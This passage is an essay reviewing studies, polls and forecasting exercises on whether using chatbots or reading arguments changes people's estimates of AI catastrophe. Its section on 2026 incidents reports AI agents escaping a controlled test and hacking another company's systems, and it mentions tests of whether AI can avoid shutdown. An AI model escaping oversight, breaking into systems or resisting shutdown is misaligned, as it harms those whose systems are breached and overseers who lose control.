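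If this prediction is right, frequent users should be less worried than occasional ones, and people should worry less as they have more sessions. The hypothetical user with 500 sessions would be an extreme example if she counted every session separately. However, most of the evidence comes from choices, which can change while people's stated probabilities stay the same.

The prediction about surprise assumes that people give extra weight to recent events. If a startling answer feels like a rare event that has just happened, concern should jump and then fade over the ordinary sessions that follow, just as the running value in the updating rule recovers from a loss within a few rounds.

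Outside the laboratory, alarm can take far longer to fade. Hertwig and Wulff call the time when people stay on alert after a harm an "experiential refractory period", and suggest that its length depends on how bad the harm was. They cite a study of 1,300 settlements that had suffered major floods, where people stayed on safer ground at first and moved back towards the river only in the second generation. A researcher testing the prediction about AI would have to say beforehand how soon the alarm should fade, because otherwise almost any result would fit.

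A weakness of this prediction is that a surprising ability is not a harm. When a chatbot unexpectedly writes a working program, the user has gained something, and in the button experiments a recent gain made people more eager to press again. The program will alarm only users who see it as a bad sign, and most of them probably see it that way because of something they had read or heard. The prediction therefore depends more on description than it first appears to.

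The prediction about capability follows from the two-factor calculation, without the description–experience gap, if people treat a chatbot as evidence about what AI can do but not about whether AI can be controlled. To test it, researchers would ask people to estimate both factors before and after using a chatbot. Only the capability estimate should change. That change should last, because people who have found out what a machine can do don't normally forget it after a few dull conversations.

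More than one of these processes could affect the same person. Someone might raise the chance of powerful AI from 0.3 to 0.6 after a week of impressive answers and lower the conditional risk from 0.1 to 0.05 after a week of harmless ones. The overall estimate would still be 3%, and a survey with a single question would show no effect. Timing could help separate the processes, since surprises tend to come with a person's first sessions and with new models, while harmless sessions accumulate in between. If surprise and reassurance both matter, concern should rise after each major release and fall until the next.

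### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company had known about it at first. The event was much closer to what the warnings had described than any conversation about holidays or recipes. The engineers who dealt with the break-in experienced it, but almost everyone else heard about it from the news and so had only a description.

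A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, gives some idea of public opinion afterwards. By then a researcher at Anthropic had also resigned publicly, saying that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity, and leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents had followed news of those calls. Some 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad.

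The share who said that AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large, chance could easily explain the three-point difference. The question also covers much more than catastrophe. A person who fears for their job can call AI's effect negative without thinking about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports another poll from the same month, found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it might take jobs.

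So the polls don't show that the incidents raised anyone's catastrophe estimate. If later surveys do find a rise over that summer, attributing it to hands-on use will be hard, because the chatbots people used themselves had not hacked anyone. Hertwig and Wulff leave open how far vicarious experience, in which someone feels what another person is going through, works like personal experience. A detailed account of a real break-in may provide some vicarious experience, and it is more concrete than an argument about hypothetical machines.

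Someone who read about the hack and then spent the day using a helpful chatbot had danger described to them but experienced none. If the results on warnings carry over to AI, many such days should weaken the effect of the news, and public concern should fall between incidents even if the systems are no safer.

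## What using a chatbot did to concern about AI

People who choose to use AI may already think differently about it from people who don't, so a fair test has to assign chatbot use at random. Two teams ran such experiments in the spring and summer of 2023, when most people had never tried a chatbot. Neither found that using one made people more worried about AI, and both found that it made them less worried in some respects.

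### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the larger experiment, which took place in July 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone improved a harsh, badly spelt email about a workplace dispute, assessed how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took a typical participant 28 minutes, and the questions about AI came straight after the tasks.

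The table shows how many people in each group agreed with four statements about AI, and how many thought they were likely to lose their job in either of two ways within five years.

| Statement | Worked without ChatGPT | Worked with ChatGPT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
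| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| Software or a robot will replace me | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

The margin of error puts the first difference between about 4 and 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two differences about jobs are small enough to be due to chance. Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction, that people who used ChatGPT would fear more for their jobs and become more negative about AI, so a bias toward their own prediction would not explain the results.

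The fall in perceived threat was about as large after adjusting for age, sex, education and income (11.5 points) and after excluding people who used ChatGPT at least once a week (10 points). It was similar for men and women. People in professional and managerial jobs were less concerned to begin with, and using ChatGPT lowered their agreement by about 6 points, compared with 16 points for everyone else, but this difference was not statistically significant.

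This is direct evidence against the direction claim, at least for an ordinary half-hour of office work. It is harder to tell how much anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe changed. A "serious threat to humanity" could mean extinction, mass unemployment or widespread false information. The researchers also reduced a five-point scale to two categories, agreement and everything else, so someone who moved from "agree" to the midpoint counts the same as someone who moved to "strongly disagree". As with the choices in Problem 3, many people may have switched categories after changing their minds only slightly.

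The experiment can't test the claim about size, because participants answered the questions only once, and a net fall of 10 points could result from many changes of mind in both directions. It also had no group that read an argument about AI instead of using a chatbot.

### Reassured or unimpressed?

The fall in concern fits the prediction that harmless use reassures people. But it also fits the prediction about capability, if participants found ChatGPT less powerful than they expected.

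Participants' written answers show a hint of disappointment. At the end of the survey, Haslberger and colleagues asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs. They used a statistical model to sort the wording of 1,003 answers into three themes, after removing 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written. People who had used ChatGPT wrote more about the limitations of current AI (by about 1.4 percentage points) and less about helping people who lose their jobs (by about 1.3 points). There was no difference in how much they wrote about ethics and safety. The differences on the first two themes were tiny, and the question was about jobs, not catastrophe.

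Most of the people who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful, and Haslberger and colleagues take this as a sign that it had not underwhelmed them. But a tool can be useful for fixing an email and still seem much less formidable than the AI described in headlines. Someone who had imagined a superhuman intellect and found a good tool for copy-editing could reasonably become less worried about humanity's future and still want to use it again.

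If participants concluded that AI is safe, a more capable chatbot that behaved just as well would give them little reason to change their minds, but if they concluded that AI is weak, such a chatbot could undo the whole effect. The survey had no separate questions about capability and danger that could have distinguished these two explanations.

After using ChatGPT, participants became more supportive of government-funded training, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and placed themselves slightly further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues emphasised these results when they published the study in the *Journal of European Public Policy* in 2025. They suggest that participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought it might harm other people.

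### First encounters

Everyone in Haslberger and colleagues' sample already had a ChatGPT account, so the experiment is a poor test of what a first encounter does. In the spring of 2023, 82% of the 34,211 people YouGov screened for the study had never used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had shocked some participants in December, that shock had already affected both those who later worked with it and those who worked without it. However, most participants were not experienced users. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23% said they never used it.

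Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, studied something closer to a first encounter. In April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots, the researchers randomly assigned 220 participants either to have a short conversation with one or not to. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Those who talked to it feared it less, enjoyed it more, and took a more critical and realistic view of what it could do.

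Participants who had talked to the chatbot were less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine. They were no less afraid of AI in more abstract or speculative areas, and no more hopeful about what it could do for society. An AI catastrophe is among the most speculative of AI's possible effects, so the most natural reading is that a pleasant conversation with a chatbot doesn't change people's estimates of how likely one is.

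That seems to conflict with the 10-point fall in people calling AI a threat to humanity, which isn't a concrete use either, but the smaller experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is about 50 points when opinion is evenly divided, so a 10-point difference is about 0.2 standard deviations. If half of the 220 participants talked to the chatbot, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference that small. Its result is therefore consistent with a conversation having either no effect on the larger fear or a modest one.

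The experiments also differed in what people did. In a conversation, people see that a chatbot can be friendly and sometimes wrong. The British participants, however, saw it do paid work for them and then answered questions about whether they would benefit from AI. An experience like theirs gives people more reason to like AI as a whole.

A much smaller classroom study from the same year, *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), had a similar result. After about 20 students practised giving instructions to ChatGPT, they saw AI as less of a threat, both to people's material interests and to what makes humans distinctive. They also reported far more positive emotions than negative ones. But the study compared the same students before and after a lesson meant to teach them the limits of AI, so the lesson itself could have reduced their sense of threat. Students may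 also have guessed what their teachers hoped to hear.

### Five evenings of friendly conversation

The reassurance prediction implies that concern keeps falling as harmless sessions accumulate, which a single session can't test. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes a longer trial with a newer model. Between March and June 2025, 52 participants recruited from a university in Singapore spent one week talking to GPT-4o as if it were a friend, for at least five minutes on each of five evenings. In another week, they kept a diary instead. The order of the two weeks was random, and participants answered the same questions at the end of each.

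| Measure | After a week of chatting | After a week of diary writing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall attitude to AI (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.40 |
| Perceived safety (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| How alive the AI seemed (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 67.8 | 51.6 |

After chatting with AI, participants thought it understood them much better, and it seemed somewhat more alive to them. They felt neither safer nor less safe, and their attitude to AI in general did not change. The two averages for overall attitude are close enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.15 points in either direction. Much as in Schmidt and colleagues' study, using the chatbot changed how people saw it but not how they saw AI in general.

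The null results on safety and general attitude are weaker evidence of no effect than they look. The "perceived safety" score combines three ratings, on scales such as anxious to relaxed, that were only loosely related. It measures how comfortable people feel around AI, which may have little to do with what they think it will do to humanity in 30 years. Also, people who chatted in the first week began the diary week only two days later. A lasting change of mind would have affected their scores for both weeks and partly cancelled out in the comparison, and the experiment had no baseline measurement that could have revealed it.

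The perceived intelligence row is the most useful for the prediction about capability. Participants apparently learned nothing new about what AI could do from five evenings of talking to a chatbot about their day. If people raise their catastrophe estimates only when a machine surprises them, these participants had no reason to raise theirs.

### Users and non-users

Surveys can follow many more people for much longer than experiments can, but people in a survey decide for themselves whether to use AI. Because of this self-selection, a difference between users and non-users may be the reason some people started using AI rather than a result of using it.

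A Danish survey shows how large the problem can be, because its first round took place in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 5,899 of the same people again in 2024. By then, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT. The table compares these users with the other respondents in both years.

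| View of AI in healthcare | Users, 2022 | Users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More benefits than risks | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Benefits and risks about equal | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| More risks than benefits | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

In 2024, users were 26.4 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits. The same people had differed by 26.4 points in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the 2024 gap is not evidence that using it made them more positive. Both groups became more negative over the two years, and the share who saw mainly risks rose slightly more among users.

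Isaksen and colleagues compared people who had started with the same opinion and reached a more favourable conclusion. Of those who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who later used a chatbot had come to see mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. Users' odds of making this change rather than staying unsure were 3.2 times those of non-users, after adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes. Among people who had seen mainly benefits in 2022, 71% of users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of non-users.

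These comparisons may still reflect who became a user. Suppose a man who enjoys new technology ticks "don't know" in 2022 because he is tired or finds the question vague. Asked again, he will probably give the positive answer typical of people like him. He is also likely to try ChatGPT. If he does, it will look as if using ChatGPT changed his mind, although his underlying opinion stayed the same. Isaksen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations of this kind, such as exposure to other AI tools or to news reports.

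The results also suggest that using ChatGPT may mainly give people an opinion. Among people who started with a definite view, users were less likely than non-users to become unsure. Among people who started unsure, users were more likely to move towards seeing mainly risks as well as towards seeing mainly benefits, in an analysis that didn't reweight the sample to match the local population. In the main analysis, the move towards risks was too uncertain to count as a finding. If use does move people in both directions, it could have a large effect without a consistent direction.

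The sample was also unusual, since participants were 65 years old on average, about half had diabetes, and only 13% of the ChatGPT users used it often. The question was about medicine, one of the concrete uses of AI for which Schmidt and colleagues found that a conversation reduced fear. A patient can expect AI to read scans well and still think it might one day escape human control.

More recent US surveys don't suggest that the people who use AI most are the least worried about it. Boing Boing's *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. Adults under 30 used AI tools the most, yet 48% of them expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 40% of all adults. In its Policy Bulletin No. 87, the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, compared heavy and light users' views of the risk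 to jobs and concluded that familiarity "does not breed comfort".

Neither result shows that using AI made anyone worried. Young adults differ from older ones in many ways, including how many working years they have left, and the Pew figures don't show whether the young people who used AI were more worried than those who didn't. Heavy users at work may have jobs that AI is especially good at, which would give them good reason to fear for those jobs even if they had never used a chatbot. Self-selection could therefore make it look as if AI had frightened its users, just as it made it look as if AI had pleased them in Denmark.

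None of these surveys compares users with non-users on the risk of catastrophe. A survey that did would have the same problem, but worse. People who expect AI to transform the world, whether for good or fatally, have a strong reason to try it, while people who think it is a fad have little reason to. Users could then give higher estimates of catastrophe than non-users even if they had learnt nothing from using AI.

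### Surprising abilities and alarming behaviour

The conjecture about AI is about people like Bengio, who saw a machine do something he had thought was decades away. The experiments gave people much milder experiences. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to see a surprising ability, or an AI system deceiving or threatening someone, and then measured their concern about catastrophe. The research on chatbot use has therefore tested the prediction that harmless use reassures people, but has barely tested the prediction that a surprising ability alarms them.

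The closest evidence comes from *Safety Nudges* (2026), an experiment in which participants used chatbots with a tool that alerted them to risks as they went along. Afterwards, they thought the chatbots' answers were less consistently correct. Asked about conversations in which the tool had been off, 27 of 45 participants described being more cautious, checking answers more closely or trusting them less. But their overall trust in AI chatbots didn't change.

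So even bad news changed how people judged the answers in front of them but not their general view. The researchers note that warnings can also make answers without them look more trustworthy. But the risks in question were those of relying on a poor answer. A person who learns that a chatbot gets facts wrong might well conclude that AI is too incompetent to threaten humanity, so we can't assume that showing people its failures would raise their estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

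There also appears to be no study that asked people for a numerical probability of catastrophe before and after they used a chatbot, although *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did so before and after a talk. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether the people who stopped agreeing in July 2023 had lowered their estimates from 6% to 4% or from 60% to 4%.

The other serious limitation is the age of the models. Of the account holders YouGov found for Haslberger and colleagues, 84% had free accounts, which at that time offered GPT-3.5 rather than the stronger GPT-4. Most participants therefore probably used a model that was already behind the best available. In *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, cautions that the results reflect AI in mid-2023 and that people may feel their jobs are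 at greater risk as AI improves.

Better models could raise or lower concern. A current system could finish all three office tasks almost perfectly, which might only make people like it more. It could also work for hours on a project that a participant had thought required a trained professional, and the participant would learn something about AI that they wouldn't learn from having it correct an email. An experiment could assign people to either kind of task and ask both groups to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. If hands-on use raises these estimates by changing what people think AI can do, the increase should appear mainly in the group given the long, difficult task.

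Haslberger has since begun to compare experience with description directly. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, a conference paper with Gingrich and Patrick Emmenegger, examines how people weigh expert forecasts against their own encounters with AI. The outcome it measures is again people's views on social policy, so even a clear result would not show whether forecasts or experience do more to change how likely people think an AI catastrophe is.

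## What written arguments did to estimates, and what explains the rise of 2023

The conjecture about AI assumes that years of written argument had barely changed most people's estimates. The evidence on this comes from a public talk, some headlines, a few short articles and two long exercises among forecasters. How much people's estimates changed seems to have depended on how much of the argument they had already heard.

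### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and prompting him to elaborate on his case, before the audience asked questions.

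In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the audience's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to impede the companies developing it. People chose one of seven ranges, and 89 answered both before and after the event. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers record as 50% to 70%.

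The median appeared to jump 20 points because it was close to the boundary between two wide ranges and a few people crossed that boundary. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The table groups audience members by how much they said they had known about the topic. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

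| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates moved further. We would expect their larger shift if an argument changes people's estimates most the first time they hear it. But the researchers asked about familiarity only afterwards. Someone who had just learnt a lot may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

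The people who attend such an event are also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll that used the same wording. Nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the topic or were experts. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the results exaggerate its effect. There was no comparison group, nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The event shows that, among people interested enough to come, an hour of description can shift stated probabilities for at least an evening.

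### Headlines and short articles

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines, a much weaker form of description, on a much broader group. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines portraying AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

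Reading the catastrophe headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses. Experiments this large can detect small effects, so the rise doesn't prove that headlines change people's views much. In the British experiment of July 2023, people who worked with ChatGPT became less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. Together, these results are the reverse of what we would expect from the conjecture. The two teams asked different questions, so we can't compare the sizes of the effects.

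Specialists seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

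Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the neutral article did. Only 87 people reached the questions after the text, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the experiment is poor evidence about the effect of reading a book.

Field's survey provides weak evidence that longer reading may affect views on AI risk. Only 15% of participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Years of reading could have caused the difference, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also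 came from a single fellowship programme, where they may have picked up both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues.

### Forecasters who argued for weeks

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About half of the 170 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), and the rest were experts on the threats. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type. Finally, they saw the other groups' forecasts and reasoning and could revise their own forecasts.

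The experts' and superforecasters' estimates stayed far apart. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts gave an average probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 90%. Dividing by 0.9, as in the two-factor calculation, puts the chance of extinction given powerful AI at about 3.3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters. The division is rough because these are group figures, but nearly all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do. A chatbot that only convinced these forecasters that powerful AI was coming could have raised their estimates by at most a ninth.

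A smaller debate followed in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might resolve their disagreement. The estimates below are of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation before 2100.

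| Group | Median hours spent | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

Each group's median estimate moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

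Even the small changes weren't all due to argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The model's release indirectly reassured them because they expected a frightened society to take more precautions.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which discoveries before 2030 would most reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best candidates was a set of tests of whether AI systems could, among other things, avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the result would close about 5% of the gap on average. The forecasters therefore didn't expect that seeing what AI could do over the next few years would settle their disagreement, which discussion had also failed to settle.

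These participants had mostly formed their views before the debate began. Their resistance to changing their minds fits the Harvard results, where familiarity was associated with smaller changes. We can infer little from it about how they reacted when they first encountered the argument.

### How a list of scenarios can raise an estimate

A description can also raise a stated probability without giving any new evidence. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains how. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability that *A* will happen instead of *B* is

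P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

Here *s*(*A*) is the support for *A* and *s*(*B*) is the support for *B*. The important assumption is that support tends to grow when someone unpacks a description into the specific ways it could come true. A reader asked about "a catastrophe caused by AI" may think of only one or two ways it could happen, or of none in any detail.

Suppose a woman gives "AI will cause a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "it won't" a support of 19. Her estimate is 1/20, or 5%. She then reads an article that divides the catastrophe into an engineered virus (which she gives 0.6), attacks on power and water supplies (0.5), a gradual loss of control over armies and economies (0.5) and everything else (0.4). Her support for catastrophe now adds up to 2, so her estimate rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%. It has almost doubled, although she read no claim that any of these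 events is likely.

Another article could lower her estimate again. If it lists ways things could go well, such as technical progress stalling, control methods working or governments stepping in, the support for "it won't" might double to 38, and her estimate would return to 2/40, or 5%. So when readers have seen only one side's scenarios, their estimates may depend as much on what they read as on the danger. The higher figure could still be right, because the first article may have reminded her of a real possibility she had overlooked.

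Warnings about AI often list specific ways it could cause harm. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026) reports an interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton named manipulation through conversation, biological viruses, computer viruses and cyberattacks, and said there were "countless other ways". He also called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable. A listener might find that number easier to believe after hearing the list.

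Breaking an event into *steps* usually has the opposite effect and lowers estimates. If a catastrophe needs four things to happen in turn, and a reader gives each of them a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is about 6%. Bengio's product of four probabilities has this structure. The effect of a long text on AI risk may therefore depend partly on whether it describes many separate ways a disaster could happen or a single way that requires many steps. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics tended to distrust arguments with several steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight.

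Surveys show that more people cite AI as a likely cause of human extinction when it is named for them. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three likely causes of human extinction within a century, and an estimated 9% of the public would have named AI. When YouGov offered a list of causes in 2023, 17% chose AI. Climate change was named by 58% of people who wrote their own answers but chosen by 38% of those given the list. This is probably because people picked fewer items from the list, which makes the higher figure for AI more striking. These percentages measure how many people mention a risk, not how probable they think it is, and some people may have thought of AI but left it out for fear of looking silly.

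### Which estimates rose?

The most useful series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so comparisons over time are reasonable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Researchers answered the next round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, summarises the findings.

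In the table, "human-level AI" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each date is the year by which researchers as a group gave a 50% chance of human-level AI, or of every occupation being automated. The last two rows concern human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
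| All occupations automatable | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median catastrophe estimate | 5% (different wording) | 5% | 10% |
| Average catastrophe estimate | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median catastrophe estimate was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, though the 2022 figure in the table is for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Still, these medians don't show that the typical researcher became much more afraid of extinction in the year of ChatGPT.

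The median doubled later, some time between October 2023 and December 2024. Even that may have been a modest change, because people like to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them move. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across three versions of the question in 2024, so the median only just reached that figure. The average rose by about two points.

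Different researchers answered each survey, and about 10% of those invited in 2024 responded. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues saw no sign that this affected opinions much. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented in the latest survey.

The wording of a question affected researchers' answers at least as much as the year in which they were asked. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which question they received. They put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away when asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability, but 34 years away when asked for its probability by a given year. Even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years in the 2022 survey, which combined both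 types of question, so wording alone does not explain the move towards earlier dates.

Polls of the public are harder to compare over time. In July 2023, 70% of voters agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities found that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. A year later, after warnings from people in the industry, about two-thirds of respondents in another American poll saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

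These polls used different questions, and none provides a figure from before ChatGPT. They show that many Americans say they take the risk seriously, but not that they began to do so in 2023. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots considered them at least somewhat helpful, so at least some people who find chatbots helpful must also think AI could destroy humanity.

Forecasting platforms don't show a clear rise either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses slang for the estimated chance of catastrophe, gives an average Metaculus forecast of 5% in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. That forecast covers all causes, so the part due to AI must be smaller, and a single figure can't show a trend. The same paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at one in six, with about 10 percentage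 points of that from AI. Ord's figure for AI was as high as the researchers' 2024 median, though he gave it two years before anyone could try ChatGPT.

The rise of 2023 is therefore clearest in forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and in the accounts of particular people. Some of the apparent rise may also come from prominent researchers who began to state their estimates in public. An estimate that someone first announces in 2023 looks like new alarm even if they had held it privately for years.

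### Three explanations compared

Hands-on use, new descriptions and revised forecasts of capability could each have raised estimates in 2023, but they should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Whose estimates rise | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on use | Mainly people who have used a chatbot | Users change more than similar non-users |
| Press coverage and open letters | Non-users too | People who follow the news closely change more |
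| Revised capability forecasts | Anyone who learns what the systems can do | Powerful AI seems closer, but no more dangerous once it exists |

Too few members of the public had used AI for hands-on use alone to explain a broad change in opinion. In the spring of 2023, only 18% of the people YouGov screened in Britain had ever used ChatGPT. If nobody else changed their mind, users would have had to raise their estimates by an average of 28 points to lift the national average by 5. The July experiment suggests that an ordinary session, if anything, lowered people's estimates. If use in the United States was nearly as low, most of the voters who wanted extinction risk to be a global priority that July had never tried the technology.

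Many more people heard of ChatGPT during 2023. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed a panel of Dutch adults through the year and collected 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from the same months. By January or February, 56% of the panel already knew of ChatGPT. Of those who didn't, 38% had heard of it by the next survey wave. Of those still unaware, 39% had heard of it by the summer wave, and 28% of the rest by the autumn wave. These rates imply that almost nine in ten people knew of it by autumn.

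News coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed, but there is no sign that it frightened them. Over the year, participants came to expect ChatGPT's effect on society to be slightly smaller and slightly better. Those whose newspapers and websites covered it more negatively did not become significantly more negative about it, and the coverage did not grow more negative over the year.

This counts against a general media panic, at least in the Netherlands. It is weaker evidence about press coverage of AI catastrophe, because the panel was asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and someone could expect ChatGPT to improve society while fearing later systems. The researchers also had to estimate each person's reading based on the outlets they said they used, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Articles about the open letters that didn't mention ChatGPT would not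 have been in the collection.

The Dutch data could help separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of hearing about it. The survey recorded whether people had tried ChatGPT or only heard of it, but Dubèl and colleagues combined these answers because they were studying awareness. Comparing how the two groups' views changed between waves would be a better test than most existing tests, even though people chose whether to try ChatGPT.

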